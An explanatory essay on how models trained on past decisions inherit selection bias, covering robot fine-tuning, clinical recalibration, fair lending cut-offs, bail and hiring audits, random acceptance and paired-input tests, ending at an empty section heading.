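Reinforcement learning trains a model on the results of its own actions, so a robot that starts by imitating a demonstrator can learn to outperform the demonstrator. But the improvement may be small. In Grislain and colleagues' driving simulations, a penalty for crashing or leaving the road barely reduced collisions.

Results for simulated robots vary widely, partly because the copy can be better or worse than the data it came from. In *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Ni and colleagues (2025) compared the copy's average reward with that of the recorded behaviour. They predict that fine-tuning should stay close to the copy if the copy does better, and keep using the old records if it does worse. One method that keeps using the records discards the copy, starts again from random weights and takes half of each training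 batch from the records.

The rule gave the right answer in 45 of the 63 settings tested and the opposite of the right answer in only three. A third of the settings started with behavioural cloning and the rest with other methods of learning from records. The rule worked well when one source was clearly better, predicting correctly in 24 of 32 settings where the copy was better and 19 of 23 where the records were. When the two were about equal, it predicted that the choice wouldn't matter, which was true in only two of eight settings.

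Li and colleagues also separate the performance a system gains in fine-tuning from the performance it temporarily loses. If a robot starts with a score of 60, drops to 40 early in fine-tuning and then climbs to 85, its final score is the original 60, minus a loss of 20, plus a gain of 45. Only the final score matters in a simulator, but the drop to 40 might rule the method out for a car on a real road.

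Continued imitation can cause a much worse drop. Many methods keep a cloning term in the training objective to stop the robot from drifting into behaviour the records don't cover. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the original records are no longer available, perhaps for privacy or licensing reasons. The cloning term then makes the robot imitate its own recent actions. If it happens to have approached an object mostly from the left, it learns to approach from the left, collects more examples of doing so and loses the other approaches. Making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger didn't prevent the collapse.

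To fix this, they freeze the copy and train only a *critic*, a second network that estimates the reward each action will lead to. In the simplest version, the frozen copy proposes several actions and the robot takes the one the critic rates highest. The table shows how the success rate on two tasks after a million steps of fine-tuning depended on when the researchers turned off the cloning term.

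| When cloning stopped | Robot arm with two cubes | Four-legged robot with a ball |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 85% | 71% |
| After 200,000 steps | 71% | 49% |
| After 500,000 steps | 53% | 50% |
| After 800,000 steps | 61% | 51% |
| Never | 40% | 19% |

Freezing also helped when the demonstrations came from six human operators of varying skill, and the robot could improve even when the original records were poor. Each result comes from only three training runs per task, but stopping immediately has a large advantage in both columns.

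Choosing among a copy's proposals restricts fine-tuning less than penalising the reward does. An action with a 1 per cent probability has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 100 proposals, and the robot will then take it if the critic rates it highest, however small its advantage. But the critic can't choose an action that the copy never proposes. When Islam and colleagues replaced the frozen copy with a simpler one that could represent only a single cluster of actions in each situation, fine-tuning failed completely. A copy that has kept the variety in its demonstrations, including some of the bad ones, may therefore be easier to improve than one that has learned only the usual action.

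### Correcting clinical tools

A common repair for clinical tools is *recalibration*, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match what happens to patients. If a model predicts a risk of 20 per cent for a group of patients and 30 per cent of them fall ill, recalibration raises the prediction to 30 per cent.

Recalibration usually doesn't change the order of patients within a group. If a model's only information is whether a doctor ordered a heart test, recalibration still leaves patients whose heart attacks were missed by doctors with the lowest score. Recalibration also wouldn't have helped the software that used cost as a proxy for illness, because its cost predictions were already accurate, and fixing it required a different label.

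*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies that tried to reduce bias, mostly racial, in clinical models. The methods included recalibration, rebalancing the training data, changing the label, and adding or removing race as an input. Thirty studies reported success, three reported failure and two found no effect. Two of the three failures were among the seven studies that used recalibration.

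The 86 per cent success rate is less impressive than it looks, because each study set its own standard for success and none asked patients or clinicians how large a reduction in bias would matter. Researchers are also more likely to publish successes. The review's classification is open to question too. It lists the study by Obermeyer and colleagues as one of two that found no effect, although a new label removed most of the racial gap in that study.

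All 35 studies analysed existing records, and none tested its correction in real clinical use. The review covers work published up to November 2022, so it does not include language models. It supports the claim that these methods can improve a fairness measure on past data, but it does not show that patients receive fairer care.

### Fairness corrections on approved loans

A lender can adjust a model's cut-offs instead of retraining it. Under one popular standard, *equal opportunity*, applicants who would repay must have the same approval rate in every group. A common way to achieve this is to give each group its own cut-off. To set the cut-offs, the lender has to know who would repay, but it knows this only for people it has already approved.

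Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, proved that such a correction can leave the old unfairness in place. For example, suppose groups A and B each have 100 good borrowers, with credit scores spread evenly from 500 to 700. The old lender approved anyone in group A with at least 500 points but required 600 in group B. Its records therefore contain all 100 good borrowers from group A but only the 50 highest-scoring ones from group B.

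The lender now wants to approve 80 per cent of the good borrowers in each group. A cut-off of 540 does this in group A. The known good borrowers in group B have scores from 600 to 700, so the lender sets the cut-off there at 620. The two groups look equal in the lender's data, but the lender actually approves 80 of the 100 good borrowers in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B.

In general, let $F^{\text{known}}_g(\theta)$ be the share of known good borrowers in group $g$ whom a cut-off of $\theta$ rejects, and $F^{\text{all}}_g(\theta)$ the share of all good borrowers in that group whom it rejects. If the correction equalises the first quantity, the remaining gap in approval rates between groups A and B is

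$$\left[F^{\text{known}}_A(\theta_A) - F^{\text{all}}_A(\theta_A)\right] - \left[F^{\text{known}}_B(\theta_B) - F^{\text{all}}_B(\theta_B)\right]$$

In the example, the gap is $(0.2 - 0.2) - (0.2 - 0.6) = 0.4$. The gap is zero if past selection distorted both groups' records equally at the chosen cut-offs. It disadvantages group B if the old lender held that group to a higher standard, which makes its known good borrowers look unusually strong. Kallus and Zhou describe this as giving one group less benefit of the doubt.

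The scores can be right for every applicant. In the example, a single cut-off of 540 would have approved 80 per cent of the good borrowers in both groups. The error comes from the correction, which treats the approved borrowers as typical of everyone who applies.

Kallus and Zhou also applied a correction of this kind to New York's stop-and-frisk records. They trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that, among the people police had stopped, it would wrongly target 11 per cent of innocent people in every racial group. They estimated that in the city's whole population the rate would still be 11 per cent for white people, but 14 per cent for Black people, 15 per cent for Black Hispanic people and 20 per cent for white Hispanic people.

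Those estimates assume that, within each race and precinct, the people police stopped resemble the people they didn't stop, even in the recorded reasons for suspicion. That is doubtful, because officers record such reasons only for people who have aroused suspicion. The figures are best read as an illustration of the theorem, which doesn't depend on them.

The remedy is to reweight the records before setting the cut-offs. Suppose the old lender had approved one in five of the group B applicants with scores between 500 and 600. The records would then contain 10 good borrowers from that range, and each would count five times. Together with the 50 good borrowers above 600, they would represent all 100 good borrowers in group B, and the lender would find the correct cut-off of 540. This method has the same limits as reject inference by reweighting, so it can't help if the old lender approved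 nobody in group B with a score below 600.

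## Auditing with the records of past decisions

A lender that equalises approval rates among its known good borrowers can still treat other applicants unfairly, and its own data won't show it. An auditor who has only those data can still learn a good deal. The auditor should first find out where each label came from, then compare the AI system with both the past decisions and their outcomes. The auditor can also look for cases that were assigned by chance to a strict or lenient decision maker.

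### Where each label came from

For every column in the training data, an auditor needs to know which person, rule or model produced the values and what a blank means. Blanks are easy to overlook because data sets often record them as ordinary labels. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes a common medical case, in which data sets count every untested patient as healthy. A lender might similarly count every refused applicant as a default. Suppose 100 of 1,000 men and 100 of 1,000 women have a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick men but only 50 of the sick women. The data will show disease rates of 8 per cent for men and 5 per cent for women. A model trained on this data may recommend fewer tests for women, which would lead to even fewer diagnoses.

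Auditors can easily find this fault by comparing the labels with the list of tests. If no untested patient has a positive label, the label is partly a record of whom doctors chose to test. Chang and Wiens point out that dropping the untested patients doesn't always fix the problem, because doctors may never test people without certain symptoms.

Tracing is much easier if the developer kept a log. Alu, Oluwadare and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation*, propose a standard record of where the data came from, which version of the model made each decision and how its accuracy differs between groups. They tried it on 1,000 simulated patients, using a formula that made men less likely than equally sick women to return to hospital within 30 days. In the audit, the share of returning patients that a logistic regression model identified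 differed by 25.6 percentage points between the sexes. For a second type of model the difference was 5.5 points, which could easily be chance.

The researchers call the built-in difference a bias, but they put it in the formula that generated the readmissions, so men in this data set really did return less often. An auditor who had only the data could not have known whether the labels were biased or the men were healthier. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* (2023) says more generally that biased labels are impossible to detect from observational data alone. It adds that comparing the label with another health outcome can sometimes help, as when Obermeyer and colleagues compared costs with chronic conditions. An auditor can learn which comparison to try by tracing how the label was produced.

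### Where the copy and the source disagree

Developers often report how closely a copy agrees with its source, but a perfect copy of a bad loan officer would score 100 per cent. The disagreements are more informative. Suppose a bank tests its copy on 10,000 old applications:

| | Copy approves | Copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Officers approved** | 6,000 loans, 300 defaults | 200 loans, 40 defaults |
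| **Officers refused** | 300 applicants, outcomes unknown | 3,500 applicants, outcomes unknown |

The copy makes the same decision as the officers on 95 per cent of the applications. Of the 200 borrowers whom only the officers approved, 20 per cent defaulted, compared with 5 per cent of those whom both approved. If the bank loses money when more than 10 per cent of borrowers default, refusing the 200 as a group would have been the right decision. But the 300 applicants whom only the copy approved never received loans, so nobody knows how many would have defaulted. The bank can therefore use its records to find out that a copy is too strict, but not that it is too lenient, and a bank that tests the copy only on approved loans will tend to overstate its accuracy.

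An auditor can at least find out where the unknown outcomes matter most. In their 2018 paper on the child-abuse hotline, De-Arteaga and colleagues trained one model to predict whether call workers would investigate a call and another to predict whether the child would later be removed from home, then plotted the two sets of predictions against each other. In the real data, the removal model gave fairly low scores to the calls that workers almost always turned away, so the two models were broadly consistent. In an altered version of the data, it gave some of those calls high scores. One of the models must be wrong about such calls. Nobody investigated them, so an auditor would have to ask the workers why they turned the calls away.

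### The outcome test

The *outcome test* is a simple check for bias that compares results among the accepted members of each group. If officers hold one group to a higher standard, its borrowers should repay more often. The test would have exposed the officer's bias against group B in the earlier example, where 90 per cent of group B's borrowers repaid, compared with 75 per cent of group A's.

The test can mislead because a biased officer changes the standard that applicants have to meet, whereas the test measures an average. If an officer approves everyone whose probability of repaying, $p$, is at least $c$, the repayment rate among borrowers is

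$$E[\,p \mid p \ge c\,]$$

The repayment rate among approved applicants depends on the threshold $c$, but also on how far above $c$ their probabilities of repayment are. Suppose a loan officer requires a probability of at least 0.8 from everyone. In group A, 50 applicants have a probability of 0.95 and 50 have 0.60. In group B, 50 have 0.85 and 50 have 0.70. The average is 0.775 in both groups, and the officer approves the 50 applicants in each group who are more likely to repay. The repayment rate is 95 per cent for group A's borrowers and 85 per cent for group B's, so comparing these rates wrongly suggests that the officer was harder on group A.

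A difference in spread can also hide a real bias. Suppose that 25 of group B's 50 better applicants have a 0.95 probability of repaying and the other 25 have a 0.85 probability, and that the officer now requires 0.9 from group B alone. Only the 25 strongest get loans, and they repay at 95 per cent, the same rate as group A's borrowers. The test detects no bias, although the officer has refused 25 people who met the standard for group A.

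Economists have tried to fix this by looking only at people who barely qualified, because their results show what the standard was. But even a perfect measure of the standard would miss *statistical discrimination*, in which a decision maker judges individuals by accurate averages for their group. Suppose that 90 per cent of group A and 75 per cent of group B would repay, and a loan officer can't tell the applicants within a group apart. If the officer requires every applicant to have at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying, all of group A get loans and none of group B do, including the three quarters who would have repaid.

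### Strict and lenient decision makers

When cases are assigned by chance, an auditor can learn something about the people who were refused. If loan applications go to whichever officer is free, a strict officer and a lenient one see similar applicants. The auditor can then use the lenient officer's records to estimate whether some of the people the strict officer refused would have repaid.

Lakkaraju and colleagues used this idea in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) to compare a model with human decision makers. Their method is called *contraction*, because it shrinks the lenient person's list of approvals until it is as short as the strict person's. Suppose each officer sees 1,000 similar applicants:

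1. The lenient officer accepts 900 of them, so the bank knows whether those 900 repaid.
2. The model ranks the 900 by risk and removes the riskiest 200.
3. That leaves 700 loans, of which 40 ended in default.
4. The strict officer also accepted 700 applicants, and 60 of them defaulted.

At the same acceptance rate, the model's choices led to a third fewer defaults. The method only removes people from the list, so it never needs the outcome of a loan that nobody made.

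A comparison with random refusals shows how hard the strict officer is to beat. If 90 of the lenient officer's 900 borrowers defaulted, removing 200 borrowers at random would leave about 70 defaults. The strict officer had only 60, so the officer wasn't just refusing people arbitrarily. The gap between 40 and 60 is about twice its standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation if the auditor made a single comparison, but a much more likely one if the auditor picked the worst of 20 strict officers.

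The comparison depends on several assumptions:

- *The two groups of applicants are alike.* If the bank sends difficult cases to its strictest officer, the officer will look worse than the model for that reason alone. An auditor can check whether the recorded facts are similar, but not whether the unrecorded ones are.
- *The officer affects repayment only by accepting or refusing.* This fails if the lenient officer also offers lower interest rates.
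- *Defaults are what matters.* The strict officer may have been trying to avoid large losses, and so accepted more small loans that were likely to fail.
- *The model would also refuse the people whom the lenient officer refused.* The test covers the lenient officer and the model working together, because the officer had already removed 100 people.

The last assumption is easy to miss. Suppose the bank replaces both officers with the model, which approves the 700 applicants it considers safest out of all 1,000. If 30 of those 700 are people whom the lenient officer refused, and all 30 would default, the model could have as many as 70 defaults, more than the strict officer had. With fewer than 20 such people, the model does better than the strict officer even in the worst case. An auditor can count these people using only the model's scores.

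Contraction also requires decision makers who differ in strictness. A lender that has applied one scorecard to everyone has no strict and lenient officers to compare. It might instead compare decisions made before and after a change in its cut-off, but only if the applicants and the economy stayed much the same.

### What chance assignment can prove

Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, call contraction a heuristic and work out what chance assignment can establish. They treat the choice of decision maker as an *instrumental variable*, something that affects who is accepted but has no other connection with the outcome. For two officers who see similar applicants, their formula for the default rate comes down to

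$$\frac{\text{lenient officer's defaults} - \text{strict officer's defaults}}{\text{lenient officer's loans} - \text{strict officer's loans}} = \frac{90-60}{900-700} = 15\%$$

If the lenient officer accepts everyone the strict one would, this is the default rate among the 200 extra borrowers. The formula applies that rate to all 1,000 applicants, which would mean 150 defaults, including 60 among the 100 people the lenient officer refused.

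The step from 200 people to 1,000 is valid only if the unrecorded facts that make the officers disagree are unrelated to the risk of default. That is hard to believe, because loan officers probably disagree most about risky applicants. Chen and colleagues prove that the formula is correct only if this assumption holds, but they consider the assumption too strong for most purposes.

Without the assumption, an auditor can still calculate a range. The lenient officer's records contain 90 defaults and 100 unknown outcomes, so the default rate among the 1,000 applicants is between 9 and 19 per cent. With the strict officer's records alone, the range would be 6 to 36 per cent. Chen and colleagues derive the narrowest range that the data support for each kind of applicant, and train a model to do as well as possible in the worst case within it. The range is widest for the kinds of people whom everyone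 refuses, so it shows how little is known about them, which a single estimate would not.

### Judges and an algorithm

Bail decisions suit these methods because many courts assign judges by rota. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used such assignments to help compare judges in New York City with an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. In one simulation, following the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Judges may care about more than the total number of offences, so the paper also looked at each category of crime and found reductions in all of them, including violent crime. The algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

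These are upper figures from a simulation. Still, they suggest that the judges were a poor model to copy.

Judges can overrule an algorithm's advice, and those cases are worth auditing separately. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The remaining 10 per cent may have known something the algorithm didn't. If a developer trained a new model on all the overrides, the other judges' errors would obscure that knowledge.

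### Measuring discrimination in bail decisions

*Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2022) uses the rota to study discrimination in 595,186 New York City cases that 268 judges handled from 2008 to 2013. The judges released 76.7 per cent of white defendants and 69.5 per cent of Black defendants. Comparing only cases from the same court and period reduced the gap from 7.2 to 6.8 percentage points.

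That gap could reflect discrimination or a difference in risk. Auditors usually control for facts such as criminal history, but this can hide discrimination as well as reveal it. If police arrest Black people more readily, a judge who relies on arrest records will treat equally risky defendants differently, and controlling for those records hides the difference.

Arnold and colleagues instead compared white and Black defendants with the same *misconduct potential*, meaning whether they would miss a court date or be arrested again if released. Nobody can observe this for defendants who are in jail, but they showed that if courts assign cases to judges at random, an auditor needs only one extra number for each group, its average misconduct risk.

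To estimate that number, they looked at how misconduct rises as judges become more lenient. Suppose judges who release 60 per cent of white defendants see misconduct in 20 per cent of those they release, and judges who release 80 per cent see it in 25 per cent. Continuing the line to a judge who releases everyone gives an average risk of 30 per cent. Suppose the same method gives 40 per cent for Black defendants. For a judge who sees 100 people from each group, the calculation might look like this:

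| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Released, no misconduct | 60 | 48 |
| Released, misconduct | 20 | 22 |
| Estimated number who would commit misconduct if released | 30 | 40 |
| Release rate among those who would not | 60/70 = 85.7% | 48/60 = 80.0% |
| Release rate among those who would | 20/30 = 66.7% | 22/40 = 55.0% |

The judge favours white defendants by 5.7 points among people who would behave and by 11.7 points among people who wouldn't. The average risk across both groups is 35 per cent, so the overall measure is $0.65 \times 5.7 + 0.35 \times 11.7$, or about 7.8 points. The raw gap in release rates is 10 points, and the remaining 2.2 points come from the difference in risk.

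An outcome test would get the direction of this judge's bias wrong. Misconduct is more common among the Black defendants the judge released (22 of 70, or 31 per cent) than among the white ones (25 per cent), so the test would indicate leniency towards Black defendants. The real data have the same pattern, with a misconduct rate 6.6 percentage points higher among released Black defendants.

In New York, Arnold and colleagues attributed 4.2 points of the 6.8-point gap, or 62 per cent, to judges treating people with the same misconduct potential differently. That was their most conservative estimate. At least 87 per cent of judges showed some such difference, and it was larger among stricter judges and those who handled fewer cases with Black defendants. Using a further model, the researchers found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, so a test for bias alone would have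 missed part of the problem.

The main weakness is that the method extrapolates to a judge who releases everyone, and no such judge exists. The result held up under different extrapolations, but all of them assume that the pattern continues beyond the most lenient judges. The evidence that judges were assigned at random is also less clear for Black defendants ($p$ = 0.10) than for white defendants ($p$ = 0.30), although the test did not reject random assignment for either group.

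The definition of misconduct matters too. New York law told judges to consider only whether defendants would return to court, whereas the main analysis also counted new arrests as misconduct. The findings were similar under other definitions. But if police are quicker to arrest Black defendants for the same behaviour, discrimination causes part of the measured difference in risk. Arnold and colleagues deliberately exclude that discrimination from their measure, so a score of zero would show that judges had not added to the unfairness, but not that the whole system was fair.

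An auditor could apply the same measure to an algorithm's decisions. An algorithm trained to imitate these judges would probably reproduce much of the 4.2-point gap, even if race were not among its inputs.

### Testing for heart attack

In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer could check doctors' testing decisions against patient outcomes because hospitals often learn later what happened to untested patients. They trained a model to predict heart attacks among emergency patients, then examined the cases where testing decisions didn't match the predicted risk.

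A mismatch alone doesn't show whether the doctor's decision or the model's prediction was right, since the doctor may have noticed something that isn't in the record. The researchers therefore looked at patients' outcomes. Doctors tested many patients whom the model rated as low-risk, and those patients gained little from the tests. Doctors also left many high-risk patients untested, and some of those patients went on to have serious heart problems or die. Financial incentives can't easily explain both errors, because a hospital that earns money from tests has no financial reason to skip the patients who need them most.

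Doctors on some shifts test more patients than doctors on others, and because patients don't choose their shift, which one they get is again largely a matter of chance. Comparing the shifts confirmed that doctors were testing too few high-risk patients and too many low-risk ones.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that doctors judge risk too simply and give too much weight to obvious symptoms such as chest pain. Chang and Wiens built this idea into their simulations, where doctors follow a simple rule when deciding whom to test but the disease follows a more complicated one. A simple rule is easy to imitate, so a model of doctors' testing decisions could agree with doctors very often and still miss the same patients they miss.

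### What the law requires

US law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* requires evidence of intent, while *disparate impact* concerns effects. Arnold and colleagues trace disparate impact to a 1971 Supreme Court case about Duke Power, a company that required a high school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job, so it was illegal whatever the company had intended. Even a rule that serves a legitimate purpose can be illegal if a less harmful rule would serve that purpose equally well.

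For lenders, a legitimate purpose has usually meant something measurable, such as cost or profitability. Lenders therefore have good reason to test their credit models for unequal effects and look for alternatives, but the doctrine doesn't prescribe a particular test. It also applies only where a statute allows it, and an April 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act separately entitles refused applicants to the reasons for the decision, and a lender can't give those reasons properly if it doesn't know what its model relies on.

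Rules for clinical software have focused on disclosure. According to Alu and colleagues, a 2023 federal rule, HTI-1, requires certified health software to tell clinicians what inputs an algorithm uses (including demographic ones), how well it performs, and what its developers did about bias. The government proposed removing much of this requirement in December 2025. The Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, has also published nonbinding principles that encourage developers to disclose known biases and gaps in their data.

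The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more specific about training data. It classes systems that score people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside approval. Developers of such systems will have to document where their training data came from and examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Those duties had not yet taken effect in December 2026, though medical devices sold in the EU already need clinical evidence that they are safe and work as intended.

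## Auditing with new tests and trials

An auditor can't answer some questions about an AI system from past records, however many there are. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives an example, adapted here to loans. Suppose a bank knows the outcomes for a quarter of a group of identical applicants, and half of those borrowers repaid. One model predicts that everyone will repay, and another predicts that everyone will default. Each is wrong in half of the known cases. If all the other applicants would repay, the first model is wrong for 12.5 per cent of the whole group and the second for 87.5 per cent. If they would all default, the figures are reversed. More records of the same kind can't show which model is better.

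Sometimes the missing outcomes exist but nobody has collected them, as when a hospital's patients get their later care elsewhere. Tracing them does little harm, so it should come first. Mansouri suggests starting with cases whose outcomes are uncertain and would greatly affect the model's error, relative to the cost of tracing them. In tests that hid known loan repayments, revealing about 16 per cent of them in this order removed a median of 61 per cent of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16 per cent when they were revealed at random. The order depends on an assumed limit on how far hidden outcomes can differ from known ones.

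A loan that the bank never made has no outcome to trace. To learn about such loans, the bank has to make some.

### Accepting some refused cases at random

The payments company Stripe had this problem with its fraud-blocking software. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* describes a model that looked accurate, but a successor built the same way a year later looked much worse. The first model had blocked much of the fraud the second needed to learn from. The simplest remedy was to let through a random 5 per cent of the payments the model would have blocked.

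Manapat explains the calculation with invented numbers. Out of a million payments, the model marks 100,000 for blocking. The company lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 of the marked payments, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 are fraudulent and 20,000 are legitimate. If the model misses another 10,000 fraudulent payments, it catches 80,000 out of 90,000, or 89 per cent.

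Letting through a flat 5 per cent of payments above the cut-off wastes money on those that are almost certainly fraudulent. It is better to let through a larger share of those just above the cut-off and very few of those with the highest scores, perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000. Payments that had a smaller chance of getting through then get more weight in the analysis.

To choose the share, it helps to start with the number of cases needed. If a fraction $p$ of $n$ randomly accepted cases turn out badly, the 95 per cent margin of error is about

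$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Suppose a bank lends 1,000 to each of 400 randomly chosen applicants it would normally refuse, and 280 default. The estimated default rate is 70 per cent, give or take 4.5 points. If the bank loses half of each defaulted loan and earns 170 on each of the others, the test costs about 120,000. Halving the margin of error takes 1,600 loans and costs about 480,000. The original 400 loans are 1 per cent of a year's refusals at a bank that refuses 40,000 people a year, but 40 per cent at one that refuses 1,000.

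A single overall estimate needs fewer cases than separate estimates for many groups. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) calculates that about 975 purely random tax audits would give an estimate precise enough to meet US federal specifications. The tax authority's 2014 research sample had 14,357 audits.

The total loss from exploring can be small if the stakes of each decision are low. In *JUBILEE* (2026), a simulation of debt collection, exploring in 8 per cent of decisions lowered the system's score by about half a per cent, though the simulation didn't measure the full effect on the money collected.

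Exceptions that staff pick are no substitute for random ones. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) cites a comparison of research grants above and below the usual funding line, which found no clear difference in citations per dollar. But the funded applications below the line were not a random sample of all those below it, so the comparison provides little evidence about the rest.

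In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) also limit how far below the cut-off a lender explores. In their simulations, a lower limit corrected the lender's estimates faster but led it to accept more people who couldn't repay. The lender still doesn't find out whether applicants below the limit would repay, and the proof that its estimates become accurate assumes that the distribution of scores has a single peak.

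The lender can also offer a smaller loan, which costs less but gives less information about who would repay the full amount. Suppose that of 100 refused applicants, 30 would repay the full loan and another 35 would repay only a small one. If the lender gives all 100 a small loan, 65 will repay it, and the lender may conclude that 65 would repay the full loan when only 30 would. In the simulations, small loans corrected the estimates more slowly but at a lower total cost.

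Random acceptance can help people whom a system has shut out. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (2023) simulated a system that approved nobody from one group. The group's approval rate rose to 53.0 per cent when the system accepted some applicants at random and let those it refused improve their applications and try again. The rate would have been 58.6 per cent if the system had never shut the group out.

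### Who pays, and when random acceptance is wrong

Tests can harm people other than the organisation that learns from them. When a card payment turns out to be fraudulent, the seller usually loses the money, so sellers pay for improving the payments company's model unless it compensates them. A borrower who defaults on a test loan may end up with debts and a damaged credit record. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud, and recommends some exploration, which means investigating more honest customers.

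Random acceptance is easiest to justify when the worst result is a modest loss to the organisation itself. A bank could lend small sums, write off test loans that go bad and keep those defaults off people's credit records. But it couldn't announce these terms in advance, because some borrowers would stop repaying and distort the results. Never testing also does harm, because the bank goes on refusing people who would have repaid.

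Randomising decisions is unethical when the likely harm is serious and falls on someone who hasn't agreed to it. A court shouldn't release a random 5 per cent of the defendants it expects to attack someone. In medicine, a randomised trial normally requires that the patient consents and that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. There is no such uncertainty when doctors have good reason to think a drug is dangerous for the patient.

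### A hiring model that looks for unfamiliar candidates

An interview takes some staff time and does the applicant little harm, so hiring is a good place to explore. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) studied 88,666 applications for consulting, finance and data jobs at a large US company. Recruiters rejected 95 per cent of applicants based on their written applications, and only about a tenth of the interviews led to a hire.

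The researchers built two models from the applications of 2016 and 2017 and tested them on 39,947 later ones. The first predicts whether an applicant would get and accept a job if interviewed, and selects those with the highest predictions. The second adds a bonus for being unlike the people in its training data. Its score for an applicant with recorded facts $x$ is

$$\hat p(x) + 1.96\sqrt{(x-\bar x)^\top V^{-1}(x-\bar x)}$$

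Here $\hat p(x)$ is the predicted probability, $\bar x$ is the average of the recorded facts, and $V$ measures how much evidence the training data contain about each kind of difference from that average. Suppose the only recorded fact is whether someone studied theatre. If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees did, the square root is about 0.31 for a theatre graduate. After the company interviews 90 more theatre graduates, the square root falls to about 0.10, so the bonus shrinks as the company learns more about them.

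| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Model using predictions only | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Model that explores | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

About 13 per cent of applicants were Black or Hispanic. The model that only predicted success cut their share of interviews by more than half, while the exploring model more than doubled it. Exploration appears to have lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points, but both models did far better than the recruiters.

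Li and colleagues needed the two estimates because many of the applicants the models chose were never interviewed. They reweighted the results of similar applicants who were, which assumes that recruiters knew nothing useful beyond the recorded facts. This assumption is easier to believe for these recruiters than for loan officers, because the recruiters never met the applicants. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and the applicants strict recruiters chose were no more likely to get jobs than those lenient recruiters chose. If recruiters had been good at spotting strengths that the records didn't show, the strict recruiters' choices should have been hired more often.

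The company still decides who gets hired, so any bias among its interviewers would affect the label. Neither model visibly learned anything during the 16-month test. The exploring model showed an advantage in learning only in simulations, such as one in which Black applicants' success rate rose until all of them would have been hired.

Exploration of this kind is also less useful to an auditor than random acceptance. The exploring model always picks the applicants with the highest scores, so the auditor has no known selection probabilities to use in weighting the results. The company gains experience with unfamiliar applicants, but the results are a poor basis for estimating how many good ones it has been refusing.

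### Silent running beside the old procedure

An organisation can run a new model beside the legacy procedure and record the model's answers without acting on them, as in the sepsis study that hid the model's scores from clinicians. This shows how often the model and the procedure disagree on today's cases and whether the model's inputs arrive on time. It is a sensible first trial because it puts nobody at risk.

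Existing data can't show the result of an action that nobody took, such as approving a loan that the officer refused. Li and colleagues describe a similar difficulty. If the exploring model selected 50 theatre graduates for interviews but the recruiters had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. If they were the best of the 50, the model would overestimate the rest.

An organisation can sometimes observe what happened after a refusal, but that may not show what would have happened under a different decision. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) follows market prices after trading software rejects a trade. The prices don't show exactly what the trade would have earned, because a real order might have moved the market. Similarly, a hospital can check whether patients flagged by a silent model developed sepsis, but not whether an alert would have helped them.

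A silent trial also tests the model only in situations that the old procedure creates. Lee's drone model would have looked excellent in a silent trial, but it failed every mission when it flew the drone itself.

### Changing one attribute at a time

A *paired-input test* gives a model the same case twice with one attribute changed. Collier's test at St George's was close to this, although it changed the applicant's race and sex together. Auditors can run a paired-input test without outcome data, as long as they can query the model. Entering the same case several times unchanged also measures the model's random error.

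The paired test misses bias carried by correlated attributes. Suppose a bank's model doesn't use an applicant's group but deducts 30 points for living in certain districts, where 80 per cent of group B and 10 per cent of group A live. Changing only the group doesn't change the score, but group B loses 24 points on average and group A loses 3. Repayment rates may or may not justify that difference, but an auditor who relied on the paired test wouldn't know to check.

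In an extension of the hiring study, Li and colleagues removed race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model's inputs. This model would automatically pass any paired test on those attributes, but its choices were far from neutral. The Asian share of interviewees rose from 43 to 63 per cent, while the white share fell from 33 to 23 per cent and the Black or Hispanic share from 24 to 14 per cent. One reason is that a large share of applicants were Asian. With race removed from the inputs, Asian applicants received larger bonuses for being unusual, because their education and work histories were less common.

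A more demanding test would also change everything the attribute affects. Rateike and colleagues use *counterfactual fairness*, which compares a person with the same person as they would be in another group, with their grades and other facts changed accordingly. This requires exact knowledge of how group membership affects each fact, so Rateike and colleagues measured it only on synthetic data. An auditor of a real system can at least change several related facts together, such as name, school and district.

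### Stress tests and the search for rare failures

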